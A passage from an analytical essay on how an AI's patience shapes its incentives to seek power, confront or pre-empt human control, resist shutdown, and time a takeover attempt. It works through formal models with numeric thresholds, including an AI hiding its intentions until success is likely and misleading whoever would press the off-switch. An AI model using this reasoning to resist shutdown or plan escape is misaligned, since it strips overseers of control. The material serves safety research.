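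In one of his examples, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. She will very probably wait, because only one of the many prizes is on offer today. Sia doesn't discount in this example, but suppose she did. If there were 100 prizes, one a day, and their values before discounting were random between 0 and 1, she would take the first prize about 73% of the time with a daily discount factor of γ = 0.5, 36% with γ = 0.9 and 12% with γ = 0.99. Without discounting, she would take it 1% of the time. So patience greatly strengthens the preference for having more choices later.

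But this preference can conflict with survival. Gallow offers Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that returns her to the same choice if she lives. If she settles on a whole plan at the start, she will probably play, because most plans begin with pulling the trigger. Patience would discourage an agent from playing if it gained something from every day alive, since each round would carry a one-in-six chance of losing a longer future. But a randomly drawn goal won't necessarily reward survival in this way.

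In the comments on the essay, a reader described a world with a million time steps, where an agent could gain more control later by improving its technology or acquiring resources early. The reader expected most agents with random desires to do this. Gallow answered that doing so may open up more plans but also leave more to chance, and that he didn't know which effect would be stronger.

The reader then objected that we should ask whether the best plan is likely to start with a step such as improving technology, rather than compare two complete plans. Suppose the agent can make small changes throughout, or spend one step on an upgrade and then make changes ten times as large. Almost every best plan could begin with the upgrade, even if any two particular plans are equally likely to come out ahead. The reader added that the example could have no uncertainty and the same number of actions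 either way, so neither of Gallow's effects would apply.

The reader seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, and patience is relevant to it. If an agent's gain each step is proportional to the size of its changes, and it gains nothing during the 20 steps the upgrade takes, upgrading is worthwhile only if 10γ²⁰ is greater than 1, which requires γ above about 0.89. The example still shows only that agents would improve their own abilities, and nobody in it loses anything as a result.

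### The best available reply

The theorems are easiest to defend if we concede that they can't establish the danger on their own. Turner and colleagues write that their results don't mathematically prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. On this view, the theorems show what to expect of an agent when we know little about its goal, and we need other evidence to determine whether training leaves us knowing that little.

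*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) strengthens the reply by extending the theorems from perfectly optimal agents to a wide range of decision-making procedures, and by showing that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. Turner also distinguishes knowing what people want from acting on it. This matters for interpreting an informal test by Thorstad, who asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster. The model said no and gave moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it understands the objection, but weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do in pursuit of a goal.

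Turner goes further and predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. That follows only if control would keep serving the AI's goal and taking control would be worth the risk.

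## When does patience make it worthwhile to remove possible interference?

Patience makes an AI more inclined to remove human control if it expects to lose its future by cooperating, but more inclined to show restraint if cooperation could last and would give it enough of what it wants. Saklakov's formal model excludes lasting cooperation, because in it humans are certain to shut down a cooperative AI eventually.

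### A model in which confrontation always works

Saklakov imagines an AI that earns a reward r in every period it runs. If it cooperates, humans shut it down for good with probability p in each period. It can instead confront them, which brings a one-off loss of C and uses up the period in which it acts. After that, it earns r in every period with no risk of shutdown.

The risk of shutdown acts as extra discounting, so cooperation is worth r/(1−γ(1−p)). Confrontation is worth −C + γr + γ²r + … = −C + γr/(1−γ).

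With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown, cooperation is worth 50.25r and confrontation 99r − C. Confrontation is the better choice if it costs less than 48.75r, or about 49 periods of reward. Keeping the risk at 1% and varying the discount factor gives these values:

| γ | Cooperation | Confrontation, before subtracting C | Highest cost worth paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 9.2r | 9r | none |
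| 0.99 | 50.25r | 99r | 48.75r |
| 0.999 | 91r | 999r | 908r |
| 0.9999 | 99r | 9,999r | 9,900r |

If a cooperating AI faces a 1% risk of shutdown in each period, it collects only 100 rewards on average before humans turn it off. However patient the AI is, cooperation can't be worth more than r/p, where r is the reward per period and p is the risk of shutdown. Here that limit is 100r. The value of confrontation has no such limit, so a patient enough AI will always confront.

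If confrontation carries no added penalty (C = 0), confronting and cooperating are equally good when (1−p)γ² − 2γ + 1 = 0. The relevant solution is γ = 1/(1+√p), or about 0.91 for a 1% risk. An AI less patient than that cooperates even at C = 0, because it would still give up one period's reward by confronting.

The threshold therefore depends on how long a period is. Suppose the risk of shutdown is 1% a year. If confronting takes a year, it is worthwhile only if the AI values next year's rewards at more than 91% of this year's. If it takes a day, the threshold falls to about 15%. So we can't infer much from the 0.91 figure about how patient a real AI would have to be.

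Saklakov also cites the theorems of Turner and colleagues to claim that a misaligned AI would have a positive incentive to confront humans under almost all reward functions. The theorems don't establish that, and the incentive in his own formula is negative whenever C is above the limit in the table.

He represents an aligned AI as one with an enormous C, because it would hate to harm or disobey people. Going by the table, a one-off penalty of 1,000r would be large enough to deter the AI with γ = 0.999 but not the one with γ = 0.9999. Thorstad calls it "rapid swamping" when an AI values some goal so highly that achievable progress on it outweighs the harm of disempowering people. He doubts that training would produce such an AI.

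### Giving something up to stay on

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves a related result without assuming a discount factor. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice early on to prevent or cause a later shutdown. The proof assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes, that its rankings are consistent and don't depend on what else is available, and that it cares only about how well it does at each step and when it shuts down.

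His example is an agent that wants to discover facts. Suppose it is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first. Suppose also that it doesn't mind whether humans shut it down right after it finds 50 facts or one step later without having found any more. It would give up the 50 facts to keep running and find the 101. With a discount factor of 0.9 it would give up as many as 90 facts, and with 0.99, up to 99.

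Developers could train less patient agents, and Thornley considers this promising. But he points out that agents become less useful as they become less patient.

Another approach is to make an agent indifferent to how long it runs. Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad (2026) examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, trained agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent could be patient in using the time it has, yet unwilling to give up anything to get more. In small grid worlds, the agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had, while choosing almost at random how long the game would last.

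Thorstad objects that this could badly hurt performance. Suppose pressing a button extends a game from two steps to five. A fully neutral agent presses it half the time, even if the extra steps would let it collect a thousand more coins.

### When an attempt can fail

In Saklakov's model, confrontation always succeeds. If it instead succeeds with probability q and leaves the AI with nothing when it fails, confrontation is worth qγr/(1−γ) − C.

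If confrontation has an even chance of success and no other downside, an AI with γ = 0.99 values it at 49.5r, slightly less than the 50.25r it expects from cooperation. An AI with γ = 0.999 values confrontation at 499.5r and cooperation at only 91r. The more patient AI therefore chooses confrontation, even though failure would leave it with nothing.

The AI with γ = 0.99 needs about a 51% chance of success. This falls to about 9% for γ = 0.999 and 1% for γ = 0.9999. A more patient AI accepts worse odds because it cares more about the distant future, which it is very unlikely to reach by cooperating. With a 1% risk of shutdown each period, a cooperative AI has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000 periods.

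Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that misaligned AIs would be in much this position under today's law. If a company can get an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 80%, it has a strong reason to turn off or reprogram one whose goals overlap by 40%. An AI that expects this has nothing to lose, so threatening further punishment does little to deter it.

Saklakov's model also assumes that winning removes every danger. If the AI would still face a hazard of h per period afterward, from accidents or rival AIs, winning is worth at most r/h, so a very patient AI needs q to be greater than h/p, even before counting C. If the hazard is 1% per period under cooperation and would be 0.1% after winning, the AI needs a better than 10% chance of winning, however patient it is. If winning would leave it in as much danger as before, confrontation isn't worthwhile even when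 the AI is certain to win.

### When cooperation can last

The most important assumption is that the risk of shutdown never falls. Any constant risk, however small, makes shutdown certain eventually. But the risk could fall if people came to trust an AI or found it increasingly hard to do without.

If the risk of shutdown starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth each period, there is an 82% chance that humans never shut the AI down. If it earns as much under human control as it would alone, even an extremely patient AI would need a better than 82% chance of winning. But if the risk levels off above zero, even at 0.01%, humans are certain to shut the AI down eventually, and a patient enough AI would again accept a small chance of winning permanent safety.

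We can extend the model to include coexistence that may or may not last. Let s be the chance that it endures, and let a be the AI's share, meaning what it gets from coexistence as a fraction of what it would get alone. Let W = r/(1−γ) be the value of having everything from now on. Coexistence is then worth about saW, and an attempt to take control is worth about qW − C. The gain from confrontation is roughly

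(q − sa)W − C.

This ignores the reward that the AI misses while it confronts people, and anything it earns from coexistence that later breaks down.

In Saklakov's model, a is 1 because the AI earns the same reward under human control as it would alone. Safety is therefore all it can gain by confronting people, and it confronts them because s is 0. If s were 0.9, the AI would need a better than 90% chance of success to make confrontation worthwhile.

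An AI that wanted more resources could get a much smaller share if it had to divide them with others. Yudkowsky and Soares, in an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that a superintelligence with open-ended preferences would want to divide the universe with as few other superintelligences as possible. But *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that mutual cooperation could bring more than dominance does, which would put a above 1.

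As an illustration with hypothetical numbers, suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of success and costs 100 units, coexistence has a 90% chance of lasting, and r is 1. The gain from confrontation depends on patience and on the AI's share:

| AI's share under coexistence | γ = 0.99 (W = 100) | γ = 0.999 (W = 1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a = 0.3 | −77 | +130 |
| a = 0.6 | −104 | −140 |

With a share of 30%, the less patient AI refrains only because of the one-off loss from attacking. It would gain from attacking once W exceeded about 435 (γ of about 0.998). With a share of 60%, the AI refrains at any level of patience, and the more patient it is, the more it would lose by attacking. The threshold between these two cases is a share of q/s, or about 56%.

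Near that line, small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. Suppose a failed attempt would still leave the AI with 10% of what it would have alone, perhaps because hidden copies survived. The AI with a 60% share would then gain from confrontation if it were patient enough for W to exceed 10,000.

All of these comparisons treat the decision as now or never. This makes sense in Saklakov's model because success is certain and the cost is fixed, so waiting only adds risk. With γ = 0.99, a 1% risk of shutdown and C = 0, confronting now is worth 99r, while waiting one period and then confronting is worth about 98r. He accepts that the analysis would be more complex if waiting improved the AI's chances or lowered its costs. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* similarly objects that a game in which each side moves once and can only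 attack or surrender is too simple to represent humans and AI. In particular, such a game gives people no way to show that they are willing to cooperate.

### Does a long future deter a risky attempt?

For the AI with a 60% share, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the value of the coexistence it gives up by attacking from 54 units to 540. The future it could win also becomes ten times more valuable. A common argument for restraint, that a patient agent would avoid risky conflict because failure would deprive it of a long future, considers only the loss.

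More patience gives more weight to the difference between q and sa, and less to the one-off losses from attacking. If q is greater than sa, the long future is a reason to attack. If q is less than sa, the argument for restraint is correct, but an impatient AI would also refrain, because the one-off losses weigh more heavily for it.

Patience can turn an attacker into a cooperator if the benefits of attacking come immediately and the losses come later. Suppose the AI with a 60% share loses nothing upfront by attacking and immediately gets 50 units, whether or not it goes on to win. Its gain from attacking is then 50 − 0.04W, which is 46 units at W = 100 and −350 at W = 10,000. Ordinary theft is often like this, since the thief gets the money now and risks prison later. An attempt to take over the world seems more likely to bring large losses at the start and most of its benefits later.

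A similar question arises for people who must decide whether to build transformative AI. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the AI either causes extinction immediately or brings rapid economic growth. A more patient population would accept a higher risk of extinction, because it gives more weight to the growth that follows survival. Patience has the opposite effect in a scenario where extinction comes some years after the AI takes over, because impatient people care less about a later loss.

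Growth can make the value of coexistence, relative to sole control, depend on the AI's patience. Suppose an AI's reward would grow by 1% a period under coexistence and by 2% under sole control. Coexistence is then worth 77% as much as sole control to an AI with a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, but only 4% as much to one with γ = 0.98. If coexistence has a 90% chance of lasting and an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding, the less patient AI would refrain and the more patient one would attack, ignoring one-off losses.

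Patience makes removing possible interference less worthwhile if cooperation leads to faster growth. Salib and Goldstein expect repeated trade between humans and AIs to create so much wealth in the long run that destroying the other side would be a poor choice. If they are right, the most patient AIs would have the strongest reason to keep the peace, because the growth rate on each path can matter far more to them than how much they would get at first.

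### What if humans act first?

Saklakov also considers a game in which humans can respond. They choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down pre-emptively, while the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Humans do best if they trust an AI that cooperates, and worst if they trust one that fights.

He argues that if the AI would lose nothing by fighting, and humans know this, they will try to shut it down first, so peace can't be stable. If fighting would leave the AI worse off, mutual trust can be stable. In his model, patience therefore also gives humans more reason to pre-empt the AI, because it strengthens the AI's incentive to fight.

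Saklakov calls his proof an "informal argument", and its conclusion depends on payoffs he describes only in words. An AI that submits to a pre-emptive shutdown gets zero, while one that fights back gets a "low" payoff. If "low" means below zero, the AI would rather submit. But humans would rather trust an AI that submits, and an AI they trust would rather fight. Neither side then has a settled best choice, so open conflict isn't inevitable.

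His conclusion is also too strong for an AI that is exactly indifferent between fighting and cooperating. Such an AI gains nothing by abandoning cooperation, so mutual trust is still an equilibrium in the usual sense, though a fragile one.

An AI that is unwilling to fight might still not be safe, because humans could mistakenly act against it first. Saklakov notes that working out whether an AI would gain from fighting may be computationally intractable. People would have to solve the AI's planning problem both with and without the option of taking over.

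Humans can also create the incentive they fear by making pre-emptive shutdown more likely. With γ = 0.9 and a 1% risk of shutdown, an AI cooperates even if confrontation requires no sacrifice. If humans raise the risk to 10%, the same AI would sacrifice up to 3.74r to escape their control. For an AI with γ = 0.99, the same increase in risk raises the limit from 48.75r to about 90r.

Saklakov suggests keeping the risk of shutdown low, perhaps with off-switches that several groups monitor together. This would help much less with a very patient AI. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% per period lowers the most reward that an AI with γ = 0.9999 would give up to remove that risk only from about 9,900r to 9,090r. To change its decision, people would have to make lasting coexistence possible or make confrontation much less likely to succeed.

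In Saklakov's model, humans shut the AI down at random, whereas real people would usually have a reason. In his reply to Thornley, Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, especially if people say how worried they are. An AI could prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked. He compares such an AI to his dog, which would like to eat things it finds on walks but drops them when told to.

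An AI would stop when people warned it of a disaster only if it cared about what they want or about the disaster itself. Patience could then strengthen its reason to stop, since a permanent disaster would matter more to a patient AI. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects AIs to resist shutdown in a catastrophe must explain why the AIs would be so confused or unconcerned about human preferences.

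Thornley worries that training might make an AI averse to only some ways of resisting shutdown. For example, an AI might learn not to block the off-switch but still be willing to mislead the person who would press it. A more patient AI would be willing to put more effort into finding such gaps.

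## Would a patient agent hurry or wait?

A patient agent loses little by waiting, so it would put off an attempt to gain resources if that improved its chance of success. It would hurry only if it might lose the chance while it waited. Physical limits would let it wait millions of years, but an AI under human control may have only until its developers replace it, and an agent with rivals may have only until one of them takes the resources.

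### What a delay costs physically

Almost all the energy that stars give off goes unused. Bostrom estimated this loss in his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste". He assumed that our supercluster of galaxies contains 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, each star could power perhaps 10⁴² computing operations per second, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷. That is enough for 10³⁸ minds at once, so each century of delay in colonising the supercluster would lose about 10³⁸ potential human lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. Even if only biological people counted, with ten billion living around each star, the loss would be more than ten trillion lives a second.

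Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to maximise total well-being should put safety first, even though these figures seem to call for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people could speed up or slow down colonisation by only years or decades. A catastrophe that prevented colonisation would lose everything. He calculated that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, since 1% of a billion years is 10 million.

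In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates how many galaxies become unreachable with each year of delay. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, distant galaxies keep passing beyond the reach of anything that leaves Earth, even at the speed of light. About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach. Ord finds that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, a loss of three galaxies.

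A rough check supports his figure. The boundary is 16.5 billion light years away, and each year of delay brings it one light year closer. When a sphere's radius shrinks by a small fraction, its volume shrinks by three times that fraction, so the yearly loss is three parts in 16.5 billion, or one in 5.5 billion. Ord's estimate before rounding was 17.5 billion galaxies, which makes the loss 3.2 galaxies a year.

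| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but about 55 galaxies |

The percentages are almost the same for spacecraft travelling at 2% of the speed of light, although slow craft can reach far fewer galaxies to begin with. The percentages depend on the expansion of space continuing to accelerate, which Ord considers well supported but not settled.

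Wasted starlight may also be a smaller loss than it seems. Stars will give off less than 0.1% of their mass as light, which is little compared with the energy an agent could get if it learned to convert a reasonable share of ordinary matter.

### Getting the resources matters more than getting them early

Ord writes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved a civilisation's chance of success by one part in 5 billion. An AI that discounts the future would need a bigger improvement, because it also loses value by getting the resources later. The table shows the longest delay an AI should accept for a 1% proportional improvement in its chance of success, such as a rise from 50% to 50.5%.

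| γ per year | Longest delay worth accepting |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | about a month |
| 0.99 | about a year |
| 0.999999 | about 10,000 years |
| 1 (no discounting) | about 50 million years |

The receding galaxies matter only to the last of these agents, because even the AI with γ = 0.999999 discounts the future about 5,000 times as fast as the reachable universe shrinks. A more patient AI should care more about whether it ever gets the resources and less about when.

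Bostrom was writing about the survival of a whole civilisation, though, and an AI could face a different catastrophe. If developers deleted it, humanity might still go on to flourish in space while the AI's goal went unmet. A patient AI would therefore have equally strong reasons not to act recklessly and not to wait until it was deleted.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers people in a somewhat similar position. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. On this basis, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his models, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

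This doesn't overturn his earlier conclusion, which gave weight to everyone who might ever live. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves how to minimise existential risk for later work. But it shows that the choice between hurrying and waiting depends heavily on what is lost during a delay. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon is more like the surgical patient than like a civilisation with billions of years ahead of it.

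### Would computing be cheaper in a colder universe?

So far, the only reason to wait has been to improve the chance of success. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that waiting could also make the resources themselves far more useful. They suggest that we see no aliens because advanced civilisations are "aestivating", the way some animals sleep through a hot summer.

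Their argument rests on a law of physics called Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of whatever receives the heat. Computers can avoid many erasures by computing reversibly, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors.

The coldest place to release heat would eventually be the background radiation left over from the Big Bang. It is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and will keep cooling for roughly 1.4 trillion years before it reaches its minimum temperature. By then, Sandberg and colleagues calculate, each unit of energy could power 10³⁰ times as much computing as it can now. Converting the Earth's mass to energy would then allow more computing than using up the entire observable universe would today.

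Without a floor, a patient agent could fall into the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Like a saver whose returns never fall, it would always do better by waiting a little longer, so it would never use its resources. The floor gives it a reason to start using them.

A patient agent would then do best to work slowly, because computing warms the computer. In one model, an agent with a fixed store of energy could double its total computing by using the energy sixteen times more slowly.

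Few agents would be patient enough to wait this long. A 10³⁰-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years averages about one part in 20 billion a year, and an agent that discounted the future any faster than that would rather compute today than wait for the floor. Even the AI with γ = 0.999999, which seems extremely patient by ordinary standards, would give the distant payoff practically no weight.

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that an advanced civilisation might get around this by pausing itself. If it discounted only the time it experienced, the wait would seem like an instant. But it could still be destroyed while paused, and a yearly risk of more than about one in 20 billion would cancel the gain.

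### Why the reply says there is no need to wait

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the 10³⁰ gain depends on a mistaken assumption. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that if Sandberg and colleagues were right, the owner of a raised weight, a charged battery or a tank of gas could get vastly more computing out of it by saving it until the universe is colder.

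Bennett and colleagues argue that a computer does not have to release its waste heat into the background radiation. Suppose an agent has a hot object and a cold one. It can run an engine on the heat that flows between them, use the engine to erase bits, and put the waste heat into the cold object until both are at the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the objects were from equal temperature at the start. The temperature of space makes no difference, so the agent gets the same amount of computing whether it starts now or in a trillion years.

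On this account, an agent capable of reversible computing benefits from waiting only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference within that matter, leaving it in equilibrium. Our universe, with its hot stars and cold planets, is nowhere near that state.

After that, the agent would do better to wait, because the only remaining temperature difference would be between its store and the background radiation. Bennett and colleagues show that the number of bits it could erase is proportional to x − 1 − ln x, where x is the store's temperature divided by the radiation's. The agent gets 0.31 units of computing if it acts when the radiation is half as hot as its store, and 1.61 if it waits until the radiation is a quarter as hot as the store.

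An agent that acts at the halfway point can't make up the difference later, because using the store also cools it. If the agent then exploits each tiny drop in temperature as soon as it happens, the agent gains almost nothing more. But even this agent could put off having to wait by enclosing some of the radiation in a container and using that as a new store, for as long as it could find more matter.

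The reply looks convincing for the universe as it is now. It is less certain to hold in the very distant future, because both arguments depend on the background radiation being able to absorb unlimited heat. Bennett and colleagues warn that this assumption could be false, and that both arguments might then fail to apply.

### Would a waiting agent still claim the resources first?

An AI's neighbours would be affected more by when it took resources than by when it used them. The two sides largely agree on when it would take them. Sandberg and colleagues expect a civilisation to expand first, gather enough raw material, and only then go to sleep. Bennett and colleagues say that the cooling of the universe gives a civilisation an extra reason to control as much of it as possible, including matter that would otherwise be useless.

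A sleeping civilisation would also have to guard what it had claimed, or latecomers might take over while it slept. Sandberg and colleagues think it would leave automatic systems in charge to stop its own members from starting early, and to stop invaders or younger civilisations from reducing the value of the stock. For example, these systems might ban other civilisations from launching self-replicating probes to colonise space on a large scale. An agent that saved its resources for the distant future could therefore restrict everyone else just as much as one that used them immediately.

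A single planet could eventually give a patient agent a great deal of computing, but two planets would give it twice as much, so an agent that wanted as much as possible would still have reason to expand. Sandberg and colleagues accept that some civilisations might stay at home if their goals had an upper limit, since one planet could then be enough. But staying at home would be risky if more expansive civilisations existed.

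"First" here means before using the resources, not necessarily right away. If nobody else wanted them, an agent could put off claiming distant galaxies for a million years and lose only 0.02% of them. It might prefer to spend that time making sure nothing went wrong.

### When someone else could get there first

An agent can lose far more by waiting if it has rivals. If there is a 1% chance each year that another agent will permanently claim the resources, the expected loss from a year's delay is about 50 million times what it would be if receding galaxies were the only source of loss.

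For example, suppose an agent has a 50% chance of securing some resources now and would have a 51% chance next year. With no rivals, it should wait if its γ is above about 0.98. If there is a 5% chance that a rival will take everything during the year, waiting gives it only a 48.45% chance overall, so even a perfectly patient agent should act now. (A rival that wanted the same things would be no threat, because its success would serve the agent's goal equally well.)

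Ord shows that an agent that stayed put until it saw a rival coming could have little warning. If a civilisation's spacecraft are fast enough, they travel only slightly behind the light from its first expansion. Ignoring the expansion of space, a civilisation that began a billion light years away and spread at half the speed of light would arrive a billion years after it first became visible. At 99% of the speed of light, the gap would be only about 10 million years.

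Ord points out that a civilisation could spread quietly and delay visible activity in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer reach anyone outside. Others would notice the civilisation only when it reached their own galaxy. The delay would waste some starlight, but a patient civilisation might not mind.

### Can an AI afford to wait for a better chance?

An AI that expects to gain more from taking control than from lasting cooperation still has to decide when to try. In many accounts of AI risk, a misaligned AI in this position hides its intentions and waits until it is almost certain to succeed. *Can the AI afford to wait?* questions whether it would wait that long, because its developers might retrain or replace it first, and it could lose its only opportunity.

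According to the essay, the first AI capable enough to make an attempt worthwhile might be well below human level at many tasks, as long as it was far above human level at others. Attempts could then come earlier than people expect, and from poorly prepared AIs.

Much depends on whether training would change the AI's goal. If an AI already performed well in training for the sake of a hidden goal, training might not systematically change that goal. But nothing in training would preserve the goal either, so it could change by accident. A more capable AI might find a way to protect its goal, and it could then safely wait. Its choice would depend on whether it gained this ability before or after it became able to make a serious attempt to seize resources.

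An example shows how patience and the risk of replacement combine. Suppose an AI can make only one attempt to seize resources, and gets nothing if it fails or if its developers replace it first. Its chance of success is 10% if it tries now and 20% if it tries next year, but its developers have a 20% chance of replacing it before then. Waiting therefore gives it an 80% × 20% = 16% chance of success. A perfectly patient AI waits, because 16% is higher than 10%. An AI that gives next year's outcomes half as much weight treats that 16% as equivalent to an 8% chance now, so it acts now.

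Patience favours waiting here only because the AI's chance is improving quickly. If next year's chance were 12%, waiting would give it 9.6% overall, and even a perfectly patient AI would act now. In general, an AI should wait only if its chance will grow enough to make up for both its discounting and the risk of replacement. With a 20% risk, a perfectly patient AI waits only if next year's chance is above 12.5%. An AI that values success next year half as much as success now waits only if that chance is above 25%.

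The same reasoning can cover more than one year. Suppose the AI's chance of failure falls by a tenth each year, so its chance of success goes from 10% to 19%, then 27%, and so on. The table shows when the AI would do best to act, with its overall chance of success in brackets.

| γ per year | 20% yearly risk of replacement | 2% yearly risk of replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | now (10%) | now (10%) |
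| 0.9 | after 2 years (17%) | after 5 years (42%) |
| 1 | after 3 years (18%) | after 16 years (60%) |

In this model, a more patient AI makes its attempt later and is more likely to succeed. A lower risk of replacement has the same effect, except on the least patient AI. With no discounting and no risk, the AI would never act, because its chance of success would always be slightly better next year.

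That doesn't make it a mistake to give AIs more security. People can use the extra years too, which the table doesn't account for. If they improved their defences in that time, the AI's chance of success might stop rising or start to fall. But if its chance is falling, an AI that still intends to make an attempt has a reason to make it sooner.

An AI might also misjudge the best moment. In the comments on the essay, one reader expected a lot of variation among the first AIs capable of an attempt, with some acting too early and others waiting too long. Another replied that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would probably behave quite rationally. The first reader agreed that such an AI would be rational in understanding the world, but doubted that it would reason as well about its own values and future versions of itself. That doubt seems reasonable,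 since developers have had little reason to train AIs for that kind of reasoning.

### Could it rely on its successors?

Replacement badly damages an AI's goal only if the successor has a different goal. Suppose that in the example with a 12% chance next year, any successor would have the same 12% chance, and the original AI would value a successor's success half as much as its own. The possibility of replacement then adds 20% × 12% × ½, or 1.2 percentage points, to the value of waiting, raising it from 9.6% to 10.8%, so a perfectly patient AI would wait. It would do so as long as it valued a successor's success at more than a sixth of its own.

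In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) gives several reasons why an AI might not trust even successors it built itself. He imagines an AI trained to make paper clips. If it built a more capable AI to collect steel, the new AI might take apart the machines the first one ran on. If it gave the new AI a copy of its own training objective, and that objective rewarded each AI only for the paper clips it made itself, the two would compete for metal.

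Even if both AIs had the same objective, they might learn different goals from it. The first AI might have learned to value bending metal because that earned it rewards. The second might discover that casting paper clips in moulds was more efficient, and come to value casting instead. By the first AI's standards, the second would then be wasting metal. Salib expects AIs to have about as much trouble as people do reading the goals inside a trained system, so the first AI couldn't simply copy the goal it had actually learned into the second.

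He considers some safer ways for an AI to improve. It could copy itself exactly, but if its goal was to bend as much metal as possible itself, each copy would want the metal for its own use. Running on faster hardware would be less risky, though he thinks even this might change an AI's priorities.

Salib predicts that AIs will first be able to recognise these dangers, then to improve themselves, and only later to give a successor the right goal. If so, an AI with roughly human abilities would want to hold off on improving itself until it could give a successor the right goal. He expects progress to level off at about that level of ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

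A patient AI would have more reason to pause before building a successor, just as it would before modifying itself. Suppose an AI could build a successor now, with a 50% chance that the successor would share its goal, or work on the problem for two years and raise the chance to 90%. It would wait if its yearly discount factor, γ, was above about 0.75. If there was also a 20% yearly risk that its developers would replace it before it finished, it would wait only if γ was above about 0.93.

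Human developers might not pause, however. As Salib points out, people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, so an AI that delayed its own improvement could still be replaced by a model that people built. He suggests that AIs might even try to hold back human research for this reason. Distrust of successors can therefore give a patient AI a reason to put off building a successor, but also a reason to act before someone else builds one.

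### Why waiting doesn't mean giving up

An AI that isn't yet powerful enough to take control has options besides trying anyway or hiding its intentions. For example, it could admit that its values differ from those of the people around it and pursue its goals without violence. One commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* argued that AIs at or slightly above human level would be more likely to choose such options for practical reasons. If doing so gave an AI something worth keeping, it would also be under less pressure to act early.

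But a patient AI could cooperate for now and still change course later. Suppose it would get 100 units of value from taking control and nothing from a failed attempt, while continued cooperation is worth 15 units. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, it is worth 10 units, and the AI cooperates. If the chance rises to 20% the following year, an attempt is worth 20 units, and the AI goes ahead. As long as people can keep the chance below 15%, the AI goes on cooperating. Its behaviour in the first year would look the same whether or not the chance later rose.

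## Does a long shared future lead rivals to cooperate or to fight?

A long shared future favours cooperation if neither side can get rid of the other, because each can punish the other later for cheating now. But if one side could win a lasting advantage by fighting, a long future makes that advantage more valuable and so favours war. Saklakov's main model treats humans as a fixed risk of shutdown, so it can't show which effect is stronger when both sides choose and each has to guess what the other will do later.

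### Why patient players can cooperate

The case for cooperation comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 3 units each, and if both cheat, they get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets more by cheating, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players who meet only once will both cheat and get 1 each.

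Now suppose they play every period, and each cooperates until the other cheats, then cheats forever. A player who cheats gains 2 units immediately but loses 2 in every later period, because the other player stops cooperating. The later losses are worth 2γ/(1−γ) today, so cheating doesn't pay if the discount factor, γ, is at least 0.5. With γ = 0.9, cheating gains 2 units and costs 18. (Here γ can include the chance that the game continues, just as it can include an AI's risk of shutdown.)

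Political scientists used this reasoning to explain how states could cooperate with no world government to enforce their agreements. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) gives the example of two states that leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could shoot down the other's. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley) cites Robert Axelrod's argument that opposing units in the trenches of the First World War cooperated because they faced each other for so long. On this view, a longer "shadow of the future" is good for peace, and international institutions can lengthen it by making sure states keep meeting.

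Patience makes cooperation possible in this game but doesn't guarantee it. If each player expects the other to cheat forever, each does best to cheat, however patient they are. McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, add that the strategies that sustain cooperation are fragile because the players may renegotiate. After someone has cheated, both players would gain by forgiving and starting again, and a player who expects forgiveness has less reason not to cheat.

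The game also has no move that can end it, which is an important difference from war. A player who has just been cheated is still there in the next period with the same power to retaliate, whereas a conquered state or a deleted AI can't retaliate.

### Patience can lead to more arms and harder bargaining

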